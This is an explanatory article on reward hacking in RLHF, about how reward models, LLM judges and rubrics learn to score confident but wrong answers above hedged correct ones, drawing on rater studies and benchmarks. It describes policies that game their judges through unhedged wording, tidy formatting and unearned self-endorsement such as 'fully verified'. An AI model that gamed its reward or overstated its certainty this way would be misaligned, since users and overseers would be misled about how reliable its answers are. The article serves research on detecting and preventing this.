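# Reward hacking through confident presentation, and why overconfident learned judges are hard to detect

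## How learned judges supply the reward in RLHF

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains a language model, called the policy, using scores from a second model, called a learned judge. People compare pairs of answers, and the judge learns from those comparisons to score answers by itself. The policy then answers a large number of questions, and training shifts it towards answers that score well. The judge can score a confident but wrong answer as if it were correct.

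Suppose a model is asked at what temperature water boils on the summit of Everest. It might answer, "I'm not sure, but I think around 70 °C, because the air pressure is so low," or it might answer, "Water boils at exactly 100 °C. This is a physical constant and holds at any altitude." The hedged answer is right, but the judge gives it 1.2 points and gives the confident, wrong answer 2.0. Training uses only these scores, so it will not correct the mistake.

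### From comparisons to a score

RLHF exists because nobody can write down a formula for a good answer. In the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Lambert treats preference data as a stand-in for the loss function (the quantity that training minimizes) that developers would write if they could.

Developers usually begin by teaching a model to follow instructions by imitating good answers. An annotator then reads two answers to the same prompt and picks the better one. The annotator may be a person or another model, as Lambert points out in *Lecture 2* of the accompanying course. When the annotator is a model, the method is called RLAIF, for reinforcement learning from AI feedback. Using a model makes comparisons cheap, but it also changes what they record. Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) argue in *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* that the policy then trains on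 one model's approximation of human values, including that model's blind spots and habits of language.

A comparison records very little of what the annotator thought. Even where annotators rate answers from 1 to 5, developers mostly keep only which answer the annotator preferred. Meta also used the size of the difference for Llama 2, but Lambert notes that it dropped this for Llama 3 after seeing diminishing gains. The comparison also omits the reason for the choice, so an annotator who picks an answer because it is right leaves the same record as one who picks it because it reads well.

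The reward model learns from these records. It is normally a language model with one added layer, which reads the model's internal state at the end of an answer and returns a single number, r. Developers fit it with the Bradley–Terry model, a 1952 formula for paired comparisons:

P(A preferred to B) = sigmoid(r(A) − r(B)), where sigmoid(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

The sigmoid turns any gap in scores into a probability. A gap of 0 gives 50%, a gap of 0.8 (as in the Everest example) gives 69%, and a gap of 3 gives 95%. Only the gap counts, so adding ten points to every answer changes nothing, and a score of 2.0 means little by itself. For each pair in the data, the loss is:

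loss = −log sigmoid(r(chosen) − r(rejected))

The loss is small when the annotator's choice outscores the other answer by a wide margin, and large when the other answer scores higher. With the Everest scores, the loss is 1.17 if the annotator chose the hedged answer and 0.37 if the annotator chose the assured one. Fitting therefore raises the scores of the kinds of answers annotators tend to choose. Neither formula has a term for truth, so correctness raises the score only to the extent that annotators chose correct answers, and an assured tone can raise it in the same way.

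In the last step the policy trains against the finished judge. The usual objective is to maximise:

average of r(prompt, answer) − β × KL(policy, starting model)

The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures how far the policy's probabilities over answers have drifted from those of the model it started as, and β sets how strongly that drift is penalized. Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026) explain in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* that the penalty is meant to keep the policy close to the starting model's answers, where the reward model is most accurate because it learned from them. The penalty also limits how much the policy can learn, and some developers now leave it out on tasks that a program can check.

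In the variant that Ackermann and colleagues use, the policy writes several answers to one prompt and the judge scores each. The update then makes answers that score above the group's average more likely and those below it less likely, in proportion to their distance from the average. If the two Everest answers were the whole group, the average would be 1.6, and the update would make the correct answer less likely and the wrong one more likely, each with weight 0.4. Over many thousands of prompts, any trait that tends to go with above-average scores becomes more common.

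Developers can also use the same scores for rejection sampling, in which they draw perhaps 10 to 30 answers per prompt, keep the highest-scoring ones and fine-tune the model on those. Best-of-N sampling picks the top-scoring answer when the model is used and doesn't change the model. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model and fits the policy directly to the comparisons.

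### Kinds of learned judge

The reward model just described is scalar, meaning it takes an answer and returns a number without giving reasons. Two related types of reward model judge correctness instead of preference. An outcome reward model learns from answers labeled right or wrong, and a process reward model learns from labels on each step of the reasoning.

An LLM judge is a general language model instructed to grade answers. It reads the question and one or more answers, often writes out some reasoning, and then gives a verdict. One widely copied prompt, which Lambert reproduces, comes from the 2023 chat benchmark MT-Bench. It instructs the judge to compare the answers impartially on helpfulness, relevance, accuracy, depth, creativity and level of detail. It also instructs the judge to disregard the order of the answers, their length and the names of the assistants, but it has no such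 instruction about how confident an answer sounds.

Some LLM judges work from a rubric, a written list of criteria. Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, proposed checklists of this sort as the reward for tasks that have no single agreed answer. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, write the reward as a weighted sum:

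r(prompt, answer) = w₁s₁ + w₂s₂ + … + w_K s_K

Here s is the judge's score on one criterion and w is that criterion's weight. A rubric for the Everest question might give 3 points for a figure near 70 °C, 2 for mentioning air pressure and 1 for clear writing. The hedged answer then scores 6 and the assured one 1, which is a large improvement on the scalar judge. But this improvement depends on the rubric's author knowing the answer. If the 3 points for the figure went to "explains the physics with authority" instead, the assured answer would score 4 and the hedged one 3.

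The choice of judge matters as well as the choice of criteria. Liu, Harrington and colleagues (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, trained the same small model on medical and scientific rubrics with five different judges, and found that changing only the judge made scores vary substantially.

A judge may also check whether the policy's answer agrees with a reference answer. This suits mathematics, where the same result can be written correctly in many ways and a simple string comparison would reject some of them. The task is much narrower than judging quality in general, but the judge can still make errors. In one of Ackermann and colleagues' training runs, true performance collapsed even though the judge had the correct answers.

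Rule-based rewards, such as unit tests for code or an exact match on a final number, do not use a learned judge. But Wang and colleagues point out that a reward based only on the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess with invented reasoning.

### Proxy reward, true quality and reward hacking

Training maximises a number called the proxy reward, which developers intend as a measure of true quality. They cannot observe true quality directly, so experiments use a substitute that plays no part in training, either a stronger judge or an answer key.

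Reward hacking means raising the proxy reward without raising true quality. Wang and colleagues cite a stricter formal definition that requires true performance to fall. The looser definition fits this subject better because it includes a policy that gains reward by learning to sound more confident while its accuracy stays the same.

Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026), in *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, split an LLM judge's score into parts:

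judge's score = true quality + bias + noise

Under this definition, hacking is under way when the average bias term rises during training while average true quality stays flat or falls. Bias is more dangerous than noise, which mostly cancels out over many answers because it raises scores as often as it lowers them. A bias raises the score every time an answer has the favoured feature, so the policy can exploit it repeatedly. In practice, nobody can measure the terms separately, because a judge returns only their sum and several biases may be mixed together in it.

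Reward hacking also differs from overfitting, in which a model memorises its training examples and does badly on new ones. Lambert draws this contrast in *Lecture 9*, using the term over-optimisation. The policy gets better at earning the judge's score on new prompts as well as old ones, while the score drifts away from what users want. Testing the policy on held-out prompts with the same judge will therefore not reveal the problem. Lambert calls the accuracy of a reward model "a proxy for a proxy", because the model imperfectly fits data that imperfectly records what people value.

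### Calibration and two kinds of overconfidence

Calibration is agreement between confidence and the actual frequency of being right. In numbers:

- 100 answers at 90% confidence, 90 of them correct: calibrated.
- 100 answers at 90% confidence, 60 of them correct: overconfident by 30 points.
- 100 answers at 60% confidence, 90 of them correct: underconfident by 30 points.

Expected calibration error is the usual summary measure of calibration. Researchers sort answers into bins by confidence, take the gap between average confidence and accuracy in each bin, and average the gaps, weighting each by the number of answers in its bin. A low error does not imply much skill, since a model that is right half the time and always reports 50% confidence scores zero, the best possible score.

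Both the policy and the judge can be overconfident, and the two are easy to confuse.

The policy is overconfident when it expresses more confidence than its accuracy warrants. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, had models answer multiple-choice questions and then rate their own confidence from 0 to 10. Ratings clustered more at the top of the scale for models that had been through preference training than for their predecessors. Wording can also show overconfidence without a numerical rating. In *Wrong with Confidence* (2026), 75.3% of wrong answers had no hedge. Hedges did carry some information, since 64.0% of hedged answers were wrong, but so were 40.2% of unhedged ones.

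The judge is overconfident when its verdicts are less reliable than they look. Tian, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Overconfidence in LLM-as-a-Judge*, measured this on 14 models with JudgeBench, a set of 350 pairs in which one answer is correct and the other subtly wrong. They read a judge's confidence in three ways:

- They asked the judge to state it.
- They ran the same comparison ten times and counted how often the majority verdict came up.
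- They took the probability that the judge assigned to its verdict, "A" or "B".

GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, judged about half the pairs correctly, and its stated confidence had a calibration error of 39 points. The best performer, Qwen3-235B, reached 77% accuracy with a calibration error of 12 points. A scalar reward model does not state its confidence, but the Bradley–Terry formula converts the gap between two scores into a probability. The 0.8-point gap in the Everest example implies a 69% probability that annotators would choose the wrong answer. Even when such probabilities are well calibrated, they predict what annotators choose, which may not be what is true.

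Reward hacking and overconfidence in the judge can each occur without the other. A judge can overstate its reliability before any policy has trained against it. *When Accuracy Gaps Fail to Certify* (2026) studies such calibration failures with the judge and the answers both held fixed. A well-calibrated judge can also be unsafe to train on. If a judge is right on 70% of pairs and reports 70% confidence, but most of its errors favour confidently worded wrong answers, the policy can still learn to produce them.

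### What confident presentation consists of

Confident presentation covers the features that make an answer look reliable without making it more correct. It takes four forms.

Unhedged wording, the plainest form of confident presentation, leaves out "perhaps", "might" or "I'm not sure, but", whether or not there is reason for doubt. Emphatic claims also add strengtheners such as "clearly", "definitely" and "undoubtedly". Researchers often count both with word lists, like those in *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models* (2026), which skips a marker directly after a negation so that "not clearly" is not counted as certainty. Missing hedges may be much more common than emphatic claims. Only 2.1% of the wrong answers in *Wrong with Confidence* fell into its "assertive" category.

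Orderly formatting means headings, numbered steps and a tidy final line, which make a guess look like a worked solution. Self-endorsement is praise for an answer, or a claim that it is correct, within the answer itself. An example is the closing line "this solution is complete and fully verified" when no one has verified it.

None of these is a fault in itself. Clear structure helps readers, and someone who knows the answer should just give it. Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026), in *One Bias After Another*, set out how a judge that is competent at the task should rank four versions of an answer, from best to worst:

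1. correct and direct
2. correct with a hedge
3. wrong with a hedge
4. wrong and direct

A judge should score a direct answer slightly above a hedged one when the answer is right and slightly below it when the answer is wrong, but it should score any right answer above any wrong one. The judge in the Everest example scored a direct wrong answer above a hedged right one. Real reward models also depart from this order. All five that Fein and colleagues tested tended to score a direct wrong answer above the same wrong answer with a hedge.

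## How raters and rubrics teach a judge to reward assurance

A judge can learn to reward a confident tone without anyone intending it. Annotators can pass the preference on when they choose between answers they can't check. Confident-looking answers can also win more often than they lose in the labeled pairs for reasons unrelated to tone. If a judge grades from a rubric, the rubric's author can write the preference in, sometimes while trying to fix a different problem.

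### Raters who cannot check an answer

Annotators can look up a single unfamiliar fact, but few will check every claim in a page of medical advice. Anyone can see at a glance how sure the page sounds. In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages* (2025), a single annotator's reading of how certain a statement sounded matched the agreed label 79% to 93% of the time, depending on the language. Wording is also nearly all a reader has to judge by. *Epistemic Integrity in Large Language Models* (Ghafouri, Mohammadzadeh and colleagues, 2024) found that how assertive people thought a model sounded correlated only weakly with the model's internal certainty.

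*Human Feedback is not Gold Standard* (Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo, 2023) reports an early test of whether this affects ratings, using that year's chat models. One group of crowdworkers marked ten kinds of error in 900 texts, including news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. A different group rated the same texts from 1 to 5 for overall quality. Refusing to answer lowered the rating most, and factual errors lowered it much less. The first group also agreed less about factual errors (0.64, where 1 is perfect agreement) than about refusals (0.94).

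Hosking and colleagues then varied the tone by using a hidden instruction to make the model answer either authoritatively or in a cautious, uncertain way. Crowdworkers marked the errors again, and the researchers checked 300 of the answers themselves. Crowdworkers underreported factual errors overall, more so in assertive answers and less so in cautious ones. They also thought the cautious answers contained more factual errors than ordinary answers did, while the researchers found that they contained fewer, apparently because they were shorter and claimed less. These crowdworkers had explicit instructions to look for factual errors, and an annotator who only has to pick the better answer has even less reason to look for them.

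Rated assertiveness correlated with rated quality at 0.68. This is weaker evidence than the error counts, because good answers may simply sound more assertive. The error counts are also limited, because the researchers were not neutral experts and had to leave refusals out of the comparison after the cautious instruction raised them from 3.5% to 24%. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with RLHF, sounded more assertive than other models at the same rated quality. The researchers called this finding preliminary, since the models differed in other ways too.

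An instruction to sound authoritative changes several things at once, so it can't show whether raters like certainty or dislike doubt. Zhou, Hwang and colleagues (2024), in *Relying on the Unreliable*, examined these two preferences separately. They counted hedges and strengtheners in four preference datasets, then scored similar phrases with an open reward model that OpenAssistant had trained on those datasets.

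| Wording | Share of chosen answers | Share of rejected answers | Average reward score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain statement | – | – | 4.03 |
| Strengthener | 2.72% | 2.95% | 0.82 |
| Hedge | 4.47% | 5.02% | −1.86 |

Hedges and strengtheners were both slightly more common in rejected answers. In direct comparisons, annotators chose hedged text 9% less often than plain text and 8% less often than text with a strengthener. They also chose plain text slightly more often than strengthened text, so they were biased against doubt but did not favor emphatic certainty.

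A user study in the same paper suggests why. Zhou and colleagues showed 25 people obscure questions about capital cities and only the opening words of a model's reply, then asked whether they would rely on the reply or look the answer up. People relied on nearly 90% of replies with a strengthener and about the same share of plain ones, but chose to look up the answer for about 90% of hedged ones. Because people already read a plain statement as confident, removing "I'm not sure" makes them much more likely to rely on an answer, while adding "undoubtedly" makes little difference.

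The reward model's preferences were much more extreme than the annotators'. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the 5.89-point gap between plain and hedged wording means a 99.7% chance that the plain version is preferred. But the test responses were fragments such as "I think it's", with no city named, and reward models are rarely trained on such text. The scores are therefore good evidence for the order of the three wordings, but poor evidence for how much a hedge lowers the score of a complete answer.

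### Rater studies from 2025 and 2026

The models in both of those studies date from 2023. Movva, Milli and colleagues (2026), in *What's In My Human Feedback?*, examined seven widely used preference datasets without deciding in advance what to look for. They trained a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents the difference between two answers with a handful of recurring features, and had a language model name each feature. They estimated how much each feature changes an answer's chance of being preferred when length stays the same.

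| Dataset | Feature of the answer | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | expresses uncertainty or deflects | −14 |
| HH-RLHF (Anthropic) | gives advice instead of asking a clarifying question | +7 |
| Reddit | gives a definitive, unqualified answer | +8 |
| Community Alignment | makes the answer depend on personal circumstances | +1 |
| PRISM | asserts definitive opinions | −8 |
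| PRISM | declines to give opinions on controversial topics | −14 |
| LMArena | uses headings, lists and bold text | +19 |

Raters' dislike of hedging depends on the setting. PRISM's organisers encouraged participants to discuss subjects such as abortion and religion, and the participants marked down both firm opinions and refusals to take a position. On LMArena, a site where the public votes between answers from competing models, tidy formatting had a larger effect than any effect of tone in the table.

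Movva and colleagues removed questions with an objectively correct answer, so these estimates cover advice and opinion, where an unqualified answer may be reasonable. The HH-RLHF feature also combines doubt with evasion. Raters may be punishing only the evasion, but a model trained on such data could learn to avoid expressing any uncertainty, so Movva and colleagues flag the feature as a reward hacking risk. HH-RLHF was also among the four datasets that Zhou and colleagues counted, so the two findings overlap.

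*Referential Uncertainty in Human–AI Collaboration* (2026) tested how hedges affect whether people accept a model's statements. When the researchers hedged every incorrect statement and no correct ones, acceptance of the incorrect statements fell from 59% to 34%, and acceptance of the correct ones barely changed. The model's own hedges were less accurate, with 69% of them falling on errors. Acceptance of the correct statements it hedged by mistake dropped from 87% to 49%. The overall differences in this condition were not statistically significant, so the drop is only suggestive. If it holds up, a model that can't reliably identify its own errors will have more of its correct statements rejected when it hedges, even if it is trying to be honest.

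Raters have some reason to favor confident answers, because models hedge wrong answers more often than right ones. But on the answers in *Wrong with Confidence*, a rater who always chose the more confident-sounding of a right and a wrong answer, and tossed a coin when they sounded equally confident, would pick the right one only about 56% of the time.

### How a shortcut becomes a weight

A simplified example shows how much of the raters' bias toward assurance the judge learns. Suppose every training pair contains one right and one wrong answer, and exactly one of the two sounds assured. Raters can check 60% of the pairs and always choose correctly on those. On the other 40%, they pick the assured answer 70% of the time, whether or not it is right.

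- If the right answer is the assured one, it wins 60% + 0.7 × 40% = 88% of pairs.
- If the wrong answer is the assured one, the right answer wins 60% + 0.3 × 40% = 72% of pairs.

Now fit a Bradley–Terry reward model with two features, each equal to 1 or 0:

r = a × correct + b × assured

The right answer leads by a + b when it is the assured one and by a − b when it isn't. Running the sigmoid backwards turns a win rate p into a score gap of ln(p / (1 − p)), which gives:

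a + b = ln(0.88 / 0.12) = 1.99

a − b = ln(0.72 / 0.28) = 0.94

Correctness therefore gets a weight of about 1.47 and assurance about 0.52. This judge does better than the one in the Everest example because it scores a right but hedged answer at 1.47 and a wrong but assured one at 0.52. But when two answers are equally right or wrong, it adds 0.52 to the assured one, giving it a predicted 63% chance of winning. It adds this bonus on every question, including those that raters could check, where tone never swayed them.

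More comparisons of the same kind won't remove the bonus. They only estimate the 0.52 more precisely. Better-informed raters help, though in a slightly surprising way:

| Pairs raters can check | Right answer wins when assured | Right answer wins when not assured | Weight on correctness | Weight on assurance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 97% | 93% | 3.03 | 0.44 |
| 60% | 88% | 72% | 1.47 | 0.52 |
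| 30% | 79% | 51% | 0.68 | 0.64 |
| 0% | 70% | 30% | 0 | 0.85 |

Going from 60% to 90% doubles the weight on correctness and barely changes the weight on assurance. Below about 29%, assurance outweighs correctness, and the judge ranks confident wrong answers above hedged right ones. Developers increasingly want feedback on work that is hard to check, which tends to move their judges towards the lower rows of the table.

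The example gives the reward model a "correct" feature, but a real one has to work out correctness from the text. If it can't do so at all, and the assured answer is right in half the pairs, raters prefer the assured answer in 58% of pairs overall. The fitted model then gives assurance a weight of 0.32, with no weight on correctness to offset it. However, a real reward model can learn that tone matters more on some subjects than on others, so it need not apply the same bonus everywhere.

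### Skewed training data

A judge can also learn to favour confident presentation even when no annotator cares about it. If the models that write better answers also use more numbered lists, lists will appear more often in the preferred answers. The comparisons alone don't show whether annotators preferred those answers for their quality or for their lists.

Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025), in *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, looked for such imbalances in 2,500 pairs from Skywork, a dataset used to train many open reward models. When only one answer in a pair had list formatting, annotators had chosen it 65.5% of the time; for jargon, the figure was 54.4%. The researchers then wrote pairs that differed mainly in one feature (length, list formatting, jargon, flattery or vagueness) and gave them to both people and reward models trained on Skywork. On average, more of a feature correlated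 at −0.12 with people's choices and +0.36 with a reward model's.

People and reward models both favored lists, so their choices mostly matched. For jargon, the data leaned only slightly one way, yet the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's on more than half the pairs. A small tilt in the data can apparently become a strong preference in the judge, although this comparison doesn't prove that the tilt was the cause.

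In *From Lists to Emojis*, Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2025) tested whether preference data that favors a format causes a reward model to favor it too. They removed every example containing the format from a preference dataset and trained a reward model on the rest. They then added a small number of pairs in which the winning answer had the format and the losing answer was the same text without it. They measured the result on 200 further pairs whose answers differed only in format. An unbiased judge should prefer the formatted version in about 50% of these pairs.

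| Biased pairs added | Preference for bold text | Preference for lists |
|---|---|---|
| None | 57.5% | 51% |
| 0.14% | 61% | 71.5% |
| 0.35% | 66% | 74% |
| 0.70% | 88% | 77.5% |

The original dataset held at most 71,600 pairs, so 0.7% is no more than about 500 pairs. So few could have such a large effect because every other example of a list had been removed, and the added pairs all favored the same format. The two answers in each pair also differed only in format, so nothing else could explain the choice. Ordinary preference data has lists among both winners and losers, so a few hundred biased pairs would probably have less effect there. The risk is greatest for features that are rare in the data, and emphatic self-endorsement may well be one of them.

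Cleaning the data didn't fully solve the problem. The reward model trained on pairs without bold text still preferred bold text 57.5% of the time. In a separate test, deleting every pair with bold text or lists removed 57% of the data and made the judge noticeably worse.

Zhang and colleagues also compared human labels with labels from GPT-4, OpenAI's 2023 model. In votes from the LMArena site, 7.6% of winning answers and 4.5% of losing ones used bold text. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the figures were 42.8% and 16.8%. Part of that difference could arise because stronger models write better and also format more. But GPT-4 Turbo also chose the bold version in 89.5% of pairs that were otherwise identical, which points to a real bias in the labeller. Using a model to label comparisons may therefore replace a moderate human preference for bold text with a stronger one.

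GPT-4's labels were much less skewed in UltraFeedback, a dataset where it scored answers separately on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness. Zhang and colleagues suggest that format had less influence on the scores because the questions were specific. A rubric should help for the same reason, but that depends on its criteria.

### Rubrics that penalise doubt

Moonshot AI, a Chinese developer, used rubrics to train its 2025 model Kimi K2 on tasks with no checkable answer, such as creative writing and open-ended questions. The model acted as its own judge, comparing pairs of its answers against a list of criteria. One criterion was to give a single, well-defined answer whenever the user expects a choice. To prevent reward hacking, Moonshot also barred answers from opening with a compliment to the user or explaining why they were good answers.

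The ban on self-justification directly addresses self-endorsement. But Moonshot says the rules also prohibited disclaimers and hedges such as "I might be wrong". The company warned that its rubrics could favour confident, assertive answers even to ambiguous questions, and that the model might sometimes overstate its certainty as a result. It did not report how often this happens.

It is easy to write a single rule that covers both "This solution is fully verified" and "I might be wrong", because both are remarks an answer makes about itself. But they have opposite effects on a reader, and removing both doesn't leave the text neutral. Participants in Zhou and colleagues' study trusted plain statements about as much as emphatic ones, so a guess without its hedge looks like a fact. Moonshot also kept updating the judge on tasks with checkable answers, which should have strengthened its preference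 for correct ones, but it is less clear that this would teach it to reward admissions of doubt.

Other rubrics try to protect honest uncertainty. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) has a language model write criteria from the viewpoint of several people. One of them is an impatient user who resents excessive hedging but considers confident nonsense worse than an honest "I'm not sure". An honesty rubric in *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) turns a similar idea into a five-point scale:

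- A confident answer that is entirely wrong gets 1.
- An unconfident answer that is entirely wrong gets 2, as does a confident answer with major errors.
- "I don't know" gets 3, as does a confident answer with minor errors.

On this scale, an entirely wrong answer scores one point higher if it is hedged, which is how a competent judge should rank such answers. The confident claim that water boils at 100 °C on Everest would get 1, but only if the judge identifies it as wrong. A judge that treats the 100 °C figure as correct has no grounds for the low mark, and under the rubric it should read the missing hedge as a sign of confidence.

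A judge can apply the impatient user's complaint about excessive hedging to any answer, but it can apply the complaint about confident nonsense only where it knows enough to recognize the nonsense. On questions beyond its knowledge, only the complaint about hedging affects the score, and the judge is in much the same position as a crowdworker who can't check the facts.

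## How much judges reward confident wording

Researchers measure how much a judge rewards confidence by using content-preserving rewrites, which change an answer's wording or layout but not its claims. For example, they might add "I'm not entirely sure, but" to the start of an answer saying that water boils at about 70 °C on Everest, then have the judge score both versions. Any difference in score then comes from the wording. In published tests, adding a hedge has changed between almost none and nearly half of a judge's verdicts.

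### Confidence ratings on the same answer

In a 2024 test, Leng and colleagues used a number instead of a phrase. They took pairs of answers from RewardBench, a benchmark in which one answer to each prompt is better than the other. They told the reward model that each answer should end with a confidence rating from 0 to 10, then added a line such as "Confidence: 2" to the answers. The low ratings were random numbers from 0 to 3 and the high ones random numbers from 7 to 10. The test had four conditions:

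| Condition | Answers compared | What a competent judge should choose | What the reward models chose |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ratings | better answer against worse answer | the better answer | mostly the better answer |
| Opposed ratings | better answer rated low against worse answer rated high | the better answer | the worse answer far more often than without ratings |
| Better answer twice | rated high against rated low | the high rating | mostly the high rating |
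| Worse answer twice | rated high against rated low | the low rating | mostly the high rating |

The reward models preferred the copy with the high rating even when both copies were of the worse answer, so a high rating earned extra reward whichever answer it was attached to. The same preference on the better answer is reasonable and wouldn't show a bias by itself. When the two answers had opposed ratings, the extra reward was often large enough to reverse a ranking the model would otherwise have got right.

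Leng and colleagues found the bias in ArmoRM, a reward model that rates several qualities of an answer and combines them into one score, and in Tulu 2 DPO. A DPO model has no scoring layer, but it can rank answers by how much more likely it makes each one than the model it started from. Every other reward model they tried also had the bias, to varying degrees. The bias was weaker when they left out the instruction about ratings and added only the number, so part of the effect depends on the instruction explaining what the number means.

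The test is better evidence for the direction of the bias than for its size in normal use. Preference datasets rarely contain confidence ratings, so the models were scoring an unfamiliar kind of text. The worse answer in a RewardBench pair may also be accurate but less helpful, in which case it doesn't clearly deserve a low confidence rating.

### Hedged answers to questions with a known answer

Fein and colleagues avoided both problems by expressing confidence in words instead of ratings and by using questions with known answers. They drew about 27,000 multiple-choice questions from four datasets covering school mathematics, academic subjects, general knowledge and mixed reasoning. The direct version of an answer read "The answer is X", and the hedged version read "I'm not entirely sure, but I think the answer is X". They tested five reward models. Four were recent and ranked near the top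 of RewardBench 2, a newer version of the benchmark. The fifth was an older OpenAssistant model built on DeBERTa, a small language model.

The table gives each model's average over the four datasets. The first column is calculated by adding the reported accuracy loss to the second.

| Reward model | Direct right answer beats direct wrong one | Hedged right answer beats direct wrong one | Hedged wrong answer beats direct wrong one |
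|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, Qwen3 8B | 76% | 53% | 13% |
| AllenAI, Llama 3.1 8B | 75% | 52% | 26% |
| Skywork, Llama 3.1 8B | 73% | 46% | 5% |
| Skywork, Qwen3 0.6B | 59% | 28% | 5% |
| OpenAssistant, DeBERTa | 50% | 40% | 34% |

A competent judge would score close to 100% in every column. Hedging the right answer lowered the models' accuracy by 22.6 points on average, and afterwards none of them did much better than chance. The OpenAssistant model's accuracy fell the least, by 9.4 points, but it was already near chance, so it had little room to fall. The clearest error is in the last column, where two of the Skywork models were given two equally wrong answers and chose the one that expressed no doubt about 19 times in 20.

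Length probably explains little of the loss, although the hedge adds seven words and some reward models give lower scores to long answers. In a separate test on mathematics problems, Fein and colleagues padded correct solutions from about 170 words to about 480. The four recent models lost between 7.5 and 25 points with the padding, and between 22.6 and 30.6 with the hedge.

A hedge could also have less effect on a judge that can identify the right answer. To check this, Fein and colleagues split the questions by whether each model had ranked the answers correctly without hedges. On mathematics, this made almost no difference. The four recent models preferred the direct version of the right answer at least 99% of the time in both groups.

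AllenAI's model did much better on PlausibleQA, a set of general-knowledge questions with believable wrong answers. It preferred the direct version of the right answer 85% of the time when it had ranked the answers correctly, but only 24% of the time when it hadn't. It also preferred a hedged wrong answer to a direct one 63% of the time. This is close to how a competent judge should behave, so a reward model can learn to treat hedges sensibly on some questions. On mathematics, though, it preferred the hedged wrong answer only 6% of the time.

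Fein and colleagues also ran a version of the ratings test in which they added "confidence: low", "medium" or "high" to the right answer. They measured the correlation between the label a model favoured and whether it had originally picked that answer. This ranged from zero for the OpenAssistant model to 0.35 for Skywork's Llama model, where 1 would be perfect. Skywork's Llama model did best with labels despite losing 27 points to hedges, so a good result with one way of expressing confidence doesn't guarantee a good result with another.

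### LLM judges and the EMBER benchmark

A reward model scores answers by the preferences it learned in training, whereas developers can tell an LLM judge to consider only correctness. Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Are LLM-Judges Robust to Expressions of Uncertainty?*, tested whether such an instruction removes the bias toward confident wording. Their benchmark, EMBER, has two parts. In the first, the judge sees a question, a reference answer and an answer from GPT-4 or Microsoft's New Bing, and must decide whether the model's answer is correct. In the second, the judge sees an instruction and two responses, without a reference, and must pick the correct one.

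Lee and colleagues took the 20 hedges and 20 strengtheners that language models use most, according to counts by Zhou and colleagues. GPT-4o inserted them into the answers, and people checked the results. The table shows how adding a hedge to a correct answer changed the accuracy of the five judges, all from 2024 or earlier. Its single answers are only those GPT-4 wrote, and in the pairs, the wrong response had no hedge or strengthener added.

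| Judge | Single correct answer, plain → hedged | Pair, both plain → right one hedged |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B | 95.0% → 47.8% | 77.0% → 46.8% |
| Llama 3 70B | 94.8% → 91.8% | 88.5% → 72.0% |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 82.6% → 77.4% | 77.3% → 58.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 86.5% → 88.5% | 92.9% → 86.3% |
| GPT-4o | 92.7% → 73.7% | 93.3% → 88.3% |

Larger judges were mostly less affected by hedging. When judges compared pairs of responses, a hedge on the correct one flipped 31% of Llama 3 8B's verdicts, 17% of Llama 3 70B's and 6% of GPT-4o's. But when GPT-4o judged single answers, a hedge flipped 20% of its verdicts on GPT-4's correct answers, even though GPT-4o was given the reference answer.

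Hedges also made judges reject more wrong answers, but Llama 3 8B did this by rejecting more answers of every kind, not by getting better at spotting errors. It accepted 53% of GPT-4's wrong answers when they were plain and 13% when they were hedged. GPT-4 had answered 844 questions correctly and 156 incorrectly, so with hedges the judge gave about 400 fewer correct verdicts on the right answers and about 60 more on the wrong ones.

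Most judges ranked plain wording first, strengthened wording second and hedged wording last, the same order that Zhou and colleagues found in a reward model's scores. In pairwise comparisons, adding a strengthener such as "undoubtedly" made a response less likely to win, whether it was right or wrong. Accuracy fell by 2 to 10 points when the right response had the strengthener. GPT-4 Turbo followed the same order in pairwise comparisons, but on single answers it accepted slightly more of GPT-4's answers, both right and wrong, when they were hedged.

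People did not share the bias when they had an answer key. Lee and colleagues gave 100 of the single answers to nine people, three for each kind of wording. The graders were right 87.3% of the time on both plain and strengthened answers, and 87.0% on hedged ones. Since the LLM judges had the same answer key, this shows that their task can be done without being swayed by hedges. It is also consistent with the studies of crowdworkers, who had to find errors themselves.

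About a fifth of the hedges in EMBER are "I cannot provide a definitive answer", "I don't know" or "seems unlikely", which are much stronger than "I think". One answer in the benchmark says that it cannot provide a definitive answer and then names a character anyway. A judge could reasonably read this as a refusal, so EMBER probably overstates the penalty for mild doubt. Lee and colleagues also tried warning the judges that such phrases might be deceptive, and having them reason before the verdict. Both reduced the bias, but neither removed it.

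In a final experiment, Lee and colleagues had Llama 3 70B compare answers from a stronger and a weaker GPT model. This time both answers could be right, or both wrong. The stronger model won 58.6% of the comparisons, but 22.8% after the researchers added hedges to its answers alone. This 36-point drop is more than twice the same judge's drop on pairs with exactly one right answer. One likely reason is that the two answers in many of the new pairs were about equally good, so little except the hedge separated them.

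### Confidence as a tie-breaker

Datta and Baitalik (2026), in *Confidence as a Tie-Breaker*, tested how confident wording affects a learned judge. They wrote a right and a wrong answer to each of 320 short factual questions, and worded each answer both assertively and with mild hedges such as "I think" and "probably". They did this in English, Hindi, Bengali and Hinglish, a mixture of Hindi and English, for a total of 5,120 answers. The judge was GPT-4o-mini, a small 2024 model, and it always had the reference answer.

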